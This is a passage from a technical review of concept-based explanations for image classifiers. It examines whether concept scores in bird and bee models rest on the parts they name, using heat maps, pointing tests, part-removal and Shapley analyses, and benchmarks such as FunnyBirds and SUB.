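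Here the rule may describe only part of a concept that the network detects in full, whereas the bird unit's name covered more than the unit detected. The high accuracy suggests that the network had learned more than either rule, although accuracy alone can't prove that it had learned the full order of the blocks. The immediate reason for the loose rules was a lack of examples. With three patches, Aleph had only 11 examples, and its rule classified 9 of them correctly. So a rule that mentions one relation isn't enough to show that the network learned only part of the concept.

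### Rules written by experts

Experts can avoid naming units by supplying the vocabulary and the rules themselves. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, did this for photographs of bees with a method called FLUENT. They trained one predictor for the bee's group and a separate one for each of four concepts. FLUENT then selects the expert rule that best fits all the predictions:

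| Group | Expert rule |
|---|---|
| Bumble bee | fuzzy body; no dense hair on the hind legs |
| Hairy leg bee | fuzzy body; dense hair on the hind legs |
| Green metallic sweat bee | green head and thorax; pollen on the hind legs; no fuzzy body; no dense hair on the hind legs |

The vocabulary includes concepts for individual parts and one for the whole object, "fuzzy body", which means fuzzy hair on the entire body. The study could have used this concept to test whether a predictor relies on the whole body, but it didn't examine which parts the predictors used. To illustrate a concept that should be present, FLUENT blacks out one patch of the image at a time and highlights the patch whose removal lowers the concept score most. The user therefore sees one patch for "fuzzy body" whether the predictor responds to the whole body or only the thorax. Mirhaji and colleagues say that the highlights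 don't guarantee that a concept is present or show the boundaries of a body part.

They measured how often the selected rule belonged to the correct group. For ResNet-152, the classifier named the correct group in 84.7% of 600 test images, but the selected rule belonged to the correct group in only 62.8%. Across all 12 networks, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. This gap isn't necessarily the share of predictions made without the proper concepts, because several other things could produce it.

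One is the scoring formula. For these bee rules, the score of rule $r$ is

$$w(r) = P(\hat\ell \mid \ell_r)\prod_{i \in r} P(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\,P(c_i),$$

where $\hat\ell$ is the predicted group, $\ell_r$ is the rule's group, $c_i$ is the state that the rule requires for concept $i$ (present or absent), and $\hat c_i$ is the predicted state. The formula takes account of how often each predictor is wrong and how common each state is. But a rule with four concepts multiplies more small numbers than a rule with two, and Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour shorter rules.

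An invented case shows how much this can matter. Take a green metallic sweat bee with no pollen visible. The classifier gets its group right, and the concept predictors correctly report a green head and thorax, no fuzzy body, no dense hair and no pollen. Assume that every predictor is right 90% of the time, with the classifier's errors split evenly between the other two groups. As in the bee data, two thirds of bees have fuzzy bodies and one third have each of the other concepts. The green bee's rule scores

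$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.033 \approx 0.0016,$$

and the bumble bee's rule scores

$$0.05 \times 0.067 \times 0.6 \approx 0.0020.$$

FLUENT would select the bumble bee rule and include "fuzzy body" in its explanation, although the predictor for that concept had correctly marked it absent. Every prediction about the photograph was right, and no detector was missing a part.

The concept labels may also be a cause. Every bee in a group had the same test labels, so every green metallic sweat bee was labeled as carrying visible pollen. Real bees don't always carry pollen, so a predictor that correctly found none in a photograph could count against the rule. The test also wasn't fully independent, because all 600 images were in the set used to estimate the classifier's error rates, and 447 appeared to come from the same observation of a bee as a training image.

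Adjusting for error rates can't reveal partial coverage either, because a "fuzzy body" predictor that responds only to the thorax will have a low error rate if the rest of the body nearly always matches. The selected rule also doesn't describe how the classifier reached its answer, as Mirhaji and colleagues state explicitly, because the classifier doesn't use the concept predictions. Someone who reads the rule as "classified as a bumble bee because its body is fuzzy" is assuming that the concept influenced the classification, which a concept bottleneck model would have guaranteed.

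### Correcting a score by hand

A wrong name does more damage when someone acts on it. In a concept bottleneck model, a user who sees that the belly in a photograph is white can change the "grey belly" score from 1 to 0. But if the score depends on the head, as many did in the CUB audit, the change affects the class prediction as if the head looked different.

Suppose that species A and B are equally common and that the "grey belly" score really indicates which of the two heads is in the picture, with 95% accuracy. The belly is white in 15% of A's birds and 90% of B's. The photograph shows a bird with A's head and a white belly. If the head and belly vary independently within each species, the odds are:

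| Evidence used | Odds of species A to species B |
|---|---|
| Head alone, before the correction | 19 to 1 |
| Head and white belly together | about 3 to 1 |
| Class predictor after the score is set to 0 | 1 to 19 |

The white belly is six times as likely in species B as in species A, so it should have reduced the odds in favor of A from 19 to 1 to about 3 to 1, leaving A as the better answer. Instead, the model behaves as if the user had said that the bird has B's head, so the correction made the prediction worse even though the user was right about the belly.

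The example gives the class predictor only one concept. With 112 concepts, the other scores would probably still reflect the bird's head and could outweigh one correction, so the user might see little change. As the user corrects more scores that depend on the head, the errors add up. This follows from the arithmetic rather than from a measurement.

Training the class predictor on the true labels, as in the independent version of the model, doesn't necessarily help. If every training image of species A has the class-level label "grey belly", the predictor learns that A never has a white belly. When a person correctly marks an unusual A as having a white belly, the correction then counts as overwhelming evidence against A. A benchmark can hide this problem by using the class-level labels as the corrections, because every correction then moves the scores towards the species' labels. A person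 describing an unusual bird would give some corrections that differ from those labels.

Partial coverage causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the "grey bird" score depends only on the back, and the model has learned that a high score is evidence for "gull". A user who sees a mostly white bird with a grey back may reasonably lower the score. The class predictor then treats the back as white and becomes less likely to predict "gull", even though a gull should have a grey back and a white belly.

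In a concept embedding model, the effect of correcting a concept is harder to predict. Setting the concept's probability to 0 makes the model pass on only the vector for "not active". But the network computes that vector from the same photograph, so the vector may still contain information about the head. The correction may therefore change the displayed score completely while leaving much of the evidence behind it in place.

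## What heat maps and pointing tests can show

A heat map is the usual way to check where in a photograph a concept score came from. It shades each area by how much it contributed to the score, so a "grey belly" detector that relies on the head should produce a map brightest on the head. A pointing test compares the brightest spot with the labelled position of the part and reports how often they match. Pointing tests can detect part substitution, at least roughly, but they provide very little information about partial coverage.

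### From a score to a map

When a model averages its features over all locations, the map follows directly from the score. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compute the map for concept $j$ as

$$F_j(u) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} c_{jk}\,E_k(u),$$

where $E_k(u)$ is feature $k$ at grid location $u$, $c_{jk}$ is that feature's weight for the concept and $d$ is the number of features. This is a class activation map with a concept's weights in place of a class's. Apart from any constant offset, it divides the mean-pooled score exactly among the locations. The grid is coarse, often only 7 by 7 cells, and enlarging it to the size of the photograph makes the map look more precise than it is.

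Other methods produce approximate maps. Grad-CAM weights each feature by its gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the feature rose slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up each pixel's gradients as the image changes from blank to the photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. These methods can produce different maps for the same score.

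Some transformer models build a summary vector for each body part as a weighted average of patch features. An attention map plots the weights, which are called attention. It shows which patches went into the summary, but not how much each patch changed the score.

### Scoring the peak

The most common score is the percentage of correct keypoints, or PCK:

$$\text{PCK@}\alpha = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\lVert \hat p_i - p_i\rVert \le \alpha\, d_i\}.$$

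Here $N$ is the number of image–concept pairs, $\hat p_i$ is the map's peak, $p_i$ is the keypoint of the part that the concept names, and $d_i$ is a reference length, such as the diagonal of the box around the bird. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a reference length of 200 pixels and an $\alpha$ of 0.15, a peak counts as correct if it is within 30 pixels of the keypoint.

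Other tests allow different distances between the peak and the annotated part. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, centre a box 90 pixels wide on the peak and require the part to lie inside it. If their images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for such networks, the box covers about 16% of the image, and a random peak would pass roughly that often. Ramachandram divides the image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches and requires the peak to be within one patch of the keypoint, so at most nine of the 1,024 patches count as correct. A score of 15% would be no better than guessing on the first test but far better than guessing on the second.

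The targets are also imprecise. A peak at the tip of a long wing can count as a miss because the keypoint is near the middle of the wing. Ramachandram averages the keypoints of the left and right wings, so if a bird has both wings spread, the "wing" target may be on its back.

### Why one peak cannot measure coverage

Suppose two "grey bird" detectors are run on an image of a bird that is grey all over. For the back, head, belly, wing and tail, one gives the responses (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the other gives (4, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9). Both heat maps peak on the back, so any pointing test gives the two detectors the same result. A concept about the whole bird also has no obvious target for the test. If any point on the bird counts as correct, both detectors pass. If the target is one particular part, a detector that responds equally everywhere passes or fails by chance, because the location of its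 peak depends on noise.

Benchmark designers usually avoid the problem by leaving out whole-object concepts. Aysel and colleagues dropped concepts about overall size, shape and colour, keeping 89 of the usual 112, and Huang and colleagues also selected concepts that relate to parts. Their results are therefore evidence about part substitution.

Coverage calls for a measure that counts parts. Let $V$ be the set of relevant parts that are visible, and $r_j$ the map's value at part $j$. The share of parts above a threshold $t$ is

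$$C(t) = \frac{|\{j \in V : r_j \ge t\}|}{|V|}.$$

The test bird should be grey all over, since a low response to a white belly would be correct. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Responses (back, head, belly, wing, tail) | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2$ | $t$ = half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| (4, 2.5, 1.5, 0.8, 0.2) | 4/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
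| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 5/5 | 0 | 0 | 5/5 |

The second detector covers anything from 2/5 to 4/5 of the bird, and the third covers everything or nothing. Setting the threshold at half the peak works better for the third detector, but if the second detector's response to the back doubled to 8, its coverage would fall from 2/5 to 1/5, even though its responses to the other four parts hadn't changed.

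Averaging the coverage over all thresholds from zero to the peak avoids having to choose one. For responses that are never negative, this average equals the mean response divided by the maximum, which is 0.2, 0.45 and 1 for the three rows. It still depends on the peak, so doubling the back's response in the second row would lower it from 0.45 to 0.325. Plotting $C(t)$ against $t$ is probably the most honest way to report coverage. CUB's keypoints are enough for a rough version, since they mark where to read the map for each part.

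### What the maps look like on birds

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues drew maps for joint and independent CBMs trained on CUB's 112 class-level concepts. They used training images on which both models predicted the concept correctly. In their examples, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image.

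These are a few pictures with no score, so they can't establish how common the problem is. The "wing pattern" map also averaged separate maps for solid, spotted and striped wings, at least some of which would be for a pattern the bird didn't have. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured the mismatch as the average distance from peak to keypoint. With LRP, it was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. A random point in such an image is on average about 114 pixels from the centre, so this is close to guessing. With Integrated Gradients on the same model, the distance was about a third larger for most parts. A poor pointing score can therefore reflect the mapping method as well as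 the model.

Furby and colleagues also found that different concepts often had similar maps. On a photograph of a Bewick's wren, for example, the maps for a brown crown and pointed wings looked much alike. The relevance generally covered the whole bird, and the eyes often stood out, which fits the head bias in the CUB audit.

The same pattern appeared in chest X-rays. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that with class-level labels, the maps for all concepts were very similar. With instance-level labels, the maps differed from one another, but for several concepts they still highlighted areas outside the annotated regions.

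### Two benchmarks

Huang and colleagues turned the pointing test into a benchmark with eight backbones, five of them convolutional networks and three transformers. They cropped each photograph to the bird and, for existing models, drew the maps with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. For each concept, they calculated the share of images containing it in which the part lay inside the 90-pixel box, then averaged over concepts. They call the result the concept trustworthiness score:

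| Model | Convolutional backbones | Transformer backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Hard CBM (yes-or-no concept scores) | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% |
| Label-free CBM (labels from CLIP) | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM (concepts added to a trained classifier) | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' own model | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

If random peaks score about 16%, the standard CBM was only slightly better than chance with convolutional backbones and worse than chance with transformers. This weakness did not show in class accuracy. Among the standard CBMs, the one with the Swin-S transformer named species most accurately, at 81.5%, but had the lowest trustworthiness score, 11.7%.

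Grad-CAM++ was developed for convolutional networks, so the transformers' low scores may partly be due to the maps failing. The scores alone are not enough to conclude that the transformers' concepts were the worst grounded.

The high scores in the last row need similar caution. Huang and colleagues' model produces its own maps, so the comparison changes both the model and the mapping method. One of its training terms also pulls map centres together for concepts about the same part and pushes them apart for concepts about different parts. Adding this term raised the score with the ResNet152 backbone from 50.4% to 64.8%. The training used no keypoints, but this term optimises something close to what the benchmark measures.

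The benchmark by Aysel and colleagues is narrower. It covers only post-hoc CBMs with a ResNet-18 backbone. They fitted a linear probe for each concept and used its weights as the $c_{jk}$ in the map formula. Instead of a box around the peak, they took the brightest twelfth of the pixels, roughly the area of one body part, and checked whether the keypoint was among them. They then repeated the test with larger regions. These are the results for the concept that contributed most to each class prediction:

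| Share of the image in the region | Keypoint inside | Expected for a random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 3/12 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 6/12 | 59.0% | 50% |

The last column gives the region's share of the image. The maps score only 5 to 9 percentage points above it, and a map that highlighted the whole bird and ignored the background could do the same without distinguishing any parts. In the same benchmark, the concept that contributed most was present in only 49.3% of test images, according to the labels. The formula for the location test doesn't exclude the remaining images, and it isn't obvious where the map for an absent concept should peak.

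Huang and colleagues report a much better figure, 34.1%, for a post-hoc CBM with the same backbone. The two results are closer than they seem, because Huang and colleagues' box was about twice as large as the smallest region here.

### Metonymy

All these tests assume that the features at the belly describe the belly. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* and found that it often fails. Metonymy is the use of one thing to stand for something related to it, as "the crown" stands for the monarchy. In a vision model, the features stored at one part can stand for the whole object.

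In a transformer this happens because each layer mixes information between patches. In simplified form, the new features of patch $i$ are

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is computed from patch $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the attention that patch $i$ pays to it. After a single layer, a belly patch can already contain information about the beak. If beak colour and leg colour tend to occur together, training can also entangle the features that represent them. Convolutional networks also mix information between locations, but more gradually.

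Aniraj and colleagues measured the leakage between parts as follows:

1. They divided each object into parts with a model that finds parts automatically, and matched these to named parts. For birds they used CUB's keypoints.
2. In "late masking", they ran the whole image through a pretrained backbone and then averaged the features inside each part. Leakage is possible here.
3. In "early masking", they blocked attention between parts in every layer, so that each part's features depended only on its own patches.
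4. They trained a linear classifier on each part's features to predict the attributes of all parts, and measured its average precision.

The part specificity of a named part $g$ is then

$$PS_g = \overline{AP}_g(\text{matching parts}) - \overline{AP}_g(\text{other parts}),$$

where $\overline{AP}_g$ is the mean precision for the attributes of $g$. If features from the belly predict belly attributes no better than features from the head do, the specificity is zero. A low value does not prove leakage, because the head and belly may really be correlated. The early-masked value controls for this, since it includes the real correlations but no leakage.

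Seven backbones allowed both kinds of masking:

| Images | Specificity, late masking | Specificity, early masking |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 0.017–0.036 | 0.040–0.070 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.018–0.061 | 0.241–0.272 |

With late masking, features from the right part predicted an attribute hardly better than features from a wrong part. For birds, even head features predicted tail and leg attributes fairly well. Early masking raised specificity for every backbone, which is strong evidence of leakage. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase as about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but the median ratios in their results are closer to twofold and sevenfold.

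The bird figures stay low even without leakage, probably because the colours of a bird's parts are much more strongly correlated than, say, wearing a hat and smiling. Even with leakage blocked, a model can therefore still predict the belly's colour from the head when the head's pixels are enough to identify the species.

Findings on chest X-rays can appear in different places, so the team used another measure for them. For each finding, they took the part whose classifier gave the highest score and checked whether it overlapped the area that radiologists had outlined. With RAD-DINO, a backbone built for chest X-rays, the part overlapped the outlined area in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. Early masking raised the figure from 40% to 90% for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, but lowered it from 43% to 36% for lung lesions. Even 62% is a modest result, because the slightest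 overlap counted. Aniraj and colleagues worry that a model might detect a disease from a related sign, such as a chest drain, rather than from the affected tissue.

Like other linear probes, the new classifiers show what information is available in the features. The experiments don't establish that any particular concept score uses the leaked information. But because that information is available, we can't conclude that the model used the belly just because it attended to the belly.

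### What a correct map supports

For a whole-object concept, leakage can make the map misleading in either direction. In the following invented cases, the bird is grey all over and each detector produces one of two maps:

| How the features and detector work | Map | Coverage | Parts the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing; detector responds only at the back | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/5 | back |
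| Back's colour copied to every location; detector responds everywhere | (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) | 5/5 | back |
| Average colour of all parts stored at the back; detector responds only there | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/5 | all five |
| No mixing; detector responds everywhere | (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) | 5/5 | all five |

The second detector has a perfect map despite its partial coverage, while the third has full coverage but looks as if it uses only the back. So the low pointing scores on CUB don't prove part substitution on their own, because a peak on the head could in principle carry information about the belly.

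A heat map is much better evidence about location when each point on it can draw on only a small patch of the image. In the 33-pixel model from the CUB audit, a peak on the belly means that the pixels in that patch produced the score. The peak doesn't show which property of the patch mattered, since a "grey belly" detector could peak in the right place but respond to stripes.

If a backbone mixes information across the image, a correct peak supports only the claim that the features stored there contributed most. In Ramachandram's example of a Tennessee warbler, attention for several concepts was on the correct part, yet the model was at least 97% confident in the wrong answer. He attributes such errors to the concept's detector rather than to attention in the wrong place. But his model uses DINOv3, which had a specificity of only 0.019 on birds in Aniraj and colleagues' late-masking test,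 so the features at the correct part may have carried information from other parts.

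## Testing a model by changing one part at a time

A heat map shows how a model responded to one unaltered photograph. Changing the belly and running the model again tests more directly whether a score depends on the belly.

Researchers can change a part in three ways. Removing it shows whether the part is necessary for the score (necessity). Removing all the other parts shows whether it can produce the score alone (sufficiency). Changing the property that the concept names in that part, for example by recolouring a grey belly white, shows whether the score responds to that property there (sensitivity). Each result holds only while the rest of the picture stays the same. For example, the belly may make no difference when the back is grey but a large difference when the back is white.

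### Hiding a part and recolouring it

People often treat removal as the standard test, but for partial coverage it can be the least informative. Suppose "the bird is grey" means that every visible part is grey, and the test bird is grey all over:

| Edit | Correct answer | Detector using every visible part | Detector using only the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the belly | grey | grey | grey |
| Hide the back | grey | grey | not grey |
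| Show only the belly | grey | grey | not grey |
| Recolour the belly white | not grey | not grey | grey |

Hiding the belly doesn't distinguish the two detectors because the remaining parts are still grey, so a good detector shouldn't change its answer either. Hiding the back exposes the faulty detector, but the tester has to know or guess which part to hide. Recolouring the belly tests the claim directly because it changes the correct answer.

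### When removing one part misleads

Removal can also make a part look irrelevant when the score does depend on it. Take a detector that fires if either the back or the belly is visibly grey, and compare it with one that needs both and one that uses only the back. The bird is again grey all over. None of these detectors uses the head, wing or tail, so the 32 possible combinations of visible parts reduce to four cases:

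| Visible parts | Either is enough | Both needed | Back only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back and belly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Belly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the "either" detector, hiding only the back or only the belly doesn't change the score, because the other part is still visible. Someone who hid one part at a time would conclude that the score doesn't depend on any part of the bird, but hiding both together reduces it to zero.

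The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this mistake by testing a part in every combination. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ parts and $v(S)$ the score when only the parts in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in score when part $i$ is added to the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in score from uncovering part $i$, taken over every order in which the parts can be uncovered one by one.

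Five parts can be revealed in 120 orders. With the "either" detector, whichever of the back and belly appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each appears before the other in 60 orders, so each has a Shapley value of 60/120 = 0.5. The head, wing and tail never change the score, so their values are 0. The five values add up to 1, the difference between the score with every part visible and the score with none visible.

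With the "both" detector, the score rises only when the later of the two parts appears. Each part is the later one in 60 orders, so the values are again 0.5 and 0.5. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish two parts that can replace each other from two parts that are both required. One more calculation can:

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{back}) - v(\text{belly}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

The interaction between the back and the belly is −1 for a detector that responds to either part, +1 for one that requires both, and 0 for one that uses only the back. For the back-only detector, the Shapley value is 1 for the back and 0 for the belly.

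Giving "either" and "both" the same values is convenient for measuring coverage. Let $v(S)$ instead be the score when the parts in $S$ are grey and the others are white. Each part then has a value of 0.2 in a perfect five-part detector, whether "grey" means some part, most parts or every part, because all five parts play the same role. If the parts are supposed to count equally, unequal values indicate uneven coverage under any of these definitions. A value of 0 does not necessarily mean that the model ignores a part, because the part may raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others, averaging to zero.

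### FunnyBirds

Removing a part from a real photograph leaves a hole or a patch. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this by drawing birds with computer graphics. Their dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on a plain body, and the software can redraw any bird without one or more of these five parts. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random.

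The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a tail is not an unusual input for the model. When several species fit the remaining parts, the label splits the probability equally among them.

Hesse and colleagues used the dataset to grade explanations of species predictions. One of their tests, single deletion, removes each part in turn and records the fall in the species' raw score. It then compares the order of these falls with the order of importance in the explanation:

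$$SD = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

where $N$ is now the number of test images and $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$, from −1 to 1. A perfect match in order scores 1, and an unrelated order scores about 0.5.

Deleting one part at a time has the same weakness as in the "either" example. Deleting any one of the five parts would not lower the model's output, so there would be no order of parts to compare. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually.

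Two other tests handle sets of parts. The preservation check keeps only the parts that an explanation marks as important and records whether the predicted species stays the same. The deletion check removes all of those parts together and records whether the prediction changes. An explanation of the "either" detector that marked only the back would pass the preservation check but fail the deletion check, because the belly could still support the score. An explanation that marked both parts would pass both.

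Another test scores whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species. A few parts can be enough, because there are 2,592 possible combinations of parts but only 50 species. A rough calculation suggests that the tail and wings alone would identify about 40% of the species. High accuracy on complete birds therefore wouldn't show that a model used all five parts. Training on incomplete birds probably makes the model learn more of the parts, which makes the removal test fairer but also makes these models less like ordinary classifiers.

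The team tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image patches, had the highest overall score, possibly because it processes the parts more independently. All the methods were better at finding important parts than at ranking them. ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by matching patches of the test image to patches from training images, was among the worst at ranking. Only 510 of 1,000 matched pairs shared a bird part, and 26.3% of the test patches contained no bird part.

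These results are a good reason to distrust an explanation's ranking of parts, even on very simple images. They don't measure whether a concept named for the whole bird rests on only some of its parts, because the models predicted species and didn't score any property of the whole bird.

### Three tests of locality

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested concept scores themselves. Their tests measure how much a score changes when the region that the concept refers to does not, or when someone covers that region:

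- **Locality leakage** searches for the change outside the concept's region that alters its score most. The search may produce pictures unlike any real image.
- **Locality intervention** compares real images with the same label for the concept and records the largest difference in its score.
- **Locality masking** covers the concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compares the average changes in score.

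The first experiments used simple pictures in which each position held a square or a triangle, chosen independently, so the shape on the left gave no clue to the shape on the right. All the concept predictors reached perfect accuracy, yet leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. So a network can depend on irrelevant regions even when they are uncorrelated with the concept in the training data.

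It matters less in practice than 0.9 suggests. Leakage is a worst case over artificial changes, and the same kind of seven-layer network did well when the changes were plain masks. The figures below are average changes in the predicted probability of a concept:

| Images and model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
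| Birds (CUB), CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB), CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO), CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO), CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On birds, hiding the named part had almost the same effect as hiding an unrelated one, which agrees with the blurring results in the CUB audit. Each mask covered all pixels within 30% of the image width from the part's keypoint, except those closer to another part. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave similar results.

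Raman and colleagues describe the changes as a loss of accuracy of at most 15%, but they measured how far the score moved, and a score can fall by 0.1 without crossing the threshold. The average also includes concepts absent from the image. For example, a "red tail" score near 0 can't fall much when a mask hides a brown tail. The small size of the changes is therefore weaker evidence than the near equality of the two columns.

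They recommend CEMs and another variant, ProbCBM, as better at separating concepts, partly because both had lower leakage on the shapes. The masking figures don't support this for CEMs. On birds, the CEM responded less to every mask, and its responses to relevant and irrelevant masks didn't differ usefully. On shapes, it was much worse than the CBM at ignoring the wrong region.

In the locality intervention test, training on a wider range of concept combinations reduced the largest differences between images with the same label. With half of the available combinations, this measure fell to 0.06 on shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. But real images differ in many ways at once, so some of the remaining difference may come from ordinary mistakes about the correct region.

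All three tests concern part substitution. Raman and colleagues exclude whole-object concepts because the relevant region for such a concept is the entire image, so no predictor can rely on anything outside it. A "grey bird" detector that uses only the back would therefore count as perfectly local.

### Are edited images a fair test?

A model may react to an edit because the picture looks strange, regardless of how the edit affects the concept. For example, a black patch over the belly adds edges and a new colour, which could lower a detector's score even if the detector doesn't use the belly. The patch could also raise a "grey" score if the detector partly confuses black with dark grey.

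Control edits can measure the general effect of disturbing a picture. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that includes them. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal features as a longer list in which only a few are active at a time. For each feature under study, the experiment blurs the patch where the feature is most active, a larger area around that patch, a random patch elsewhere and a larger random area. It then compares how these blurs affect the feature and the aircraft classifier. A separate experiment suppresses the feature inside the network, to distinguish the importance of the image region from that of the feature.

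For birds, another body part of similar size is often a better control than a random patch, which may land on empty sky. Recolouring needs its own control, such as changing the belly from one shade of grey to another with the same software. If this edit lowers the "grey bird" score as much as painting the belly white, the detector is probably reacting to traces of the editing.

More realistic images reduce the problem. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 pictures of CUB species with one attribute changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to leave out unusual details like this and draw an ordinary Blue Jay. The team therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the parts of the two calculations that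 were most alike, which made the Blue Jay more likely to have a yellow crown. They reduced the averaging as the pictures took shape and discarded the second picture.

For each pairing of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model was most confident that the new attribute was present. People then checked samples, and the team dropped any attribute that looked right in less than 90% of the pictures checked. The final set covers 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 pairings.

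In Bader and colleagues' example, a CBM shown the yellow-crowned Blue Jay still predicted a blue crown, and its full list of predicted concepts was identical to that for an ordinary Blue Jay. They report that CBMs could not reliably detect the changed attributes, whether trained on class-level or image-level labels, and neither could the vision-language models they tested. This is strong evidence that concept scores often follow the species, because the filtering makes it unlikely that the new attribute was invisible.

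The pictures show new birds, though, and are not exact edits of existing photographs. Posture, lighting and other feathers can change along with the crown, so comparing two pictures doesn't isolate the crown as cleanly as redrawing a FunnyBird would. A yellow-crowned Blue Jay is also an unusual bird, even if the picture looks natural.

Birds whose backs and bellies naturally differ in colour allow a similar test without editing, and CUB's separate labels for the two parts can identify them. If a "grey bird" detector gives grey-backed birds the same scores whether their bellies are grey or white, it may be ignoring the belly. Comparing birds within one species is safer, because different species also differ in shape and in the colours of other parts, though a few species may not have suitable variation. This comparison gives weaker evidence about cause than editing does, but editing artefacts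 can't explain its result, so it would be convincing if both methods gave the same result.

### Is ignoring a missing part a fault?

A detector whose score holds when the belly is removed may just be robust, which is useful because real photographs often hide parts of a bird. Penalising every detector whose score holds when a part is removed would favour fragile models.

This objection to removal as a test of coverage is sound, but it doesn't apply to a detector that uses only the back. That detector still works when the belly is removed, but fails when only the belly is visible. The "either" detector works with either of its two parts alone, so the parts are redundant, and removing one doesn't matter because the other is enough. Its coverage is still partial, because it never uses the head, wing or tail.

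However, under the "every visible part" reading, the "either" detector's redundancy makes it wrong about any bird with a grey back and a visible white belly.

### Generating images to find out what a unit responds to

Some recent methods name the units inside a model by generating test pictures. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first collects the real images that activate a unit most strongly and crops them to the active region. It then groups the crops, uses a vision-language model to propose names for each group, and generates new pictures from each name. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real images.

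For one unit, pictures of a "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and pictures of "small round beards" only 0.26, although both names came from the unit's strongest images. Across a ResNet-50, the average rate was 86.3% for the new method and 57.9% for the earlier CLIP-Dissect, with both using the same list of possible names. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, which discards names with low rates before calculating the average. Without that step, its average was 72.9%.

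A unit can have a high activation rate for a concept whether it responds to the whole object or only to a part. Ji and colleagues describe a unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and disabling it mostly reduced accuracy on cats and related animals. Nearly any generated picture of a cat will include its eyes, so "cat" could also get a high rate. Pictures of a cat from behind, a cat with its eyes covered and a close-up of the eyes alone would help distinguish the two cases. A unit for the whole cat should respond to the first two, while a unit for eyes should respond only to the third.

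An automated agent can choose such pictures itself. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a bottleneck from a small selection of features found by a sparse autoencoder and uses an agent called MAIA to name them. Agents of this kind can generate or edit pictures to check, for example, whether a feature responds to colour or shape. The experiments take too many resources to run on a full list of 8,192 features, but they are feasible for the 34 or so that the method selected on a ten-class dataset.

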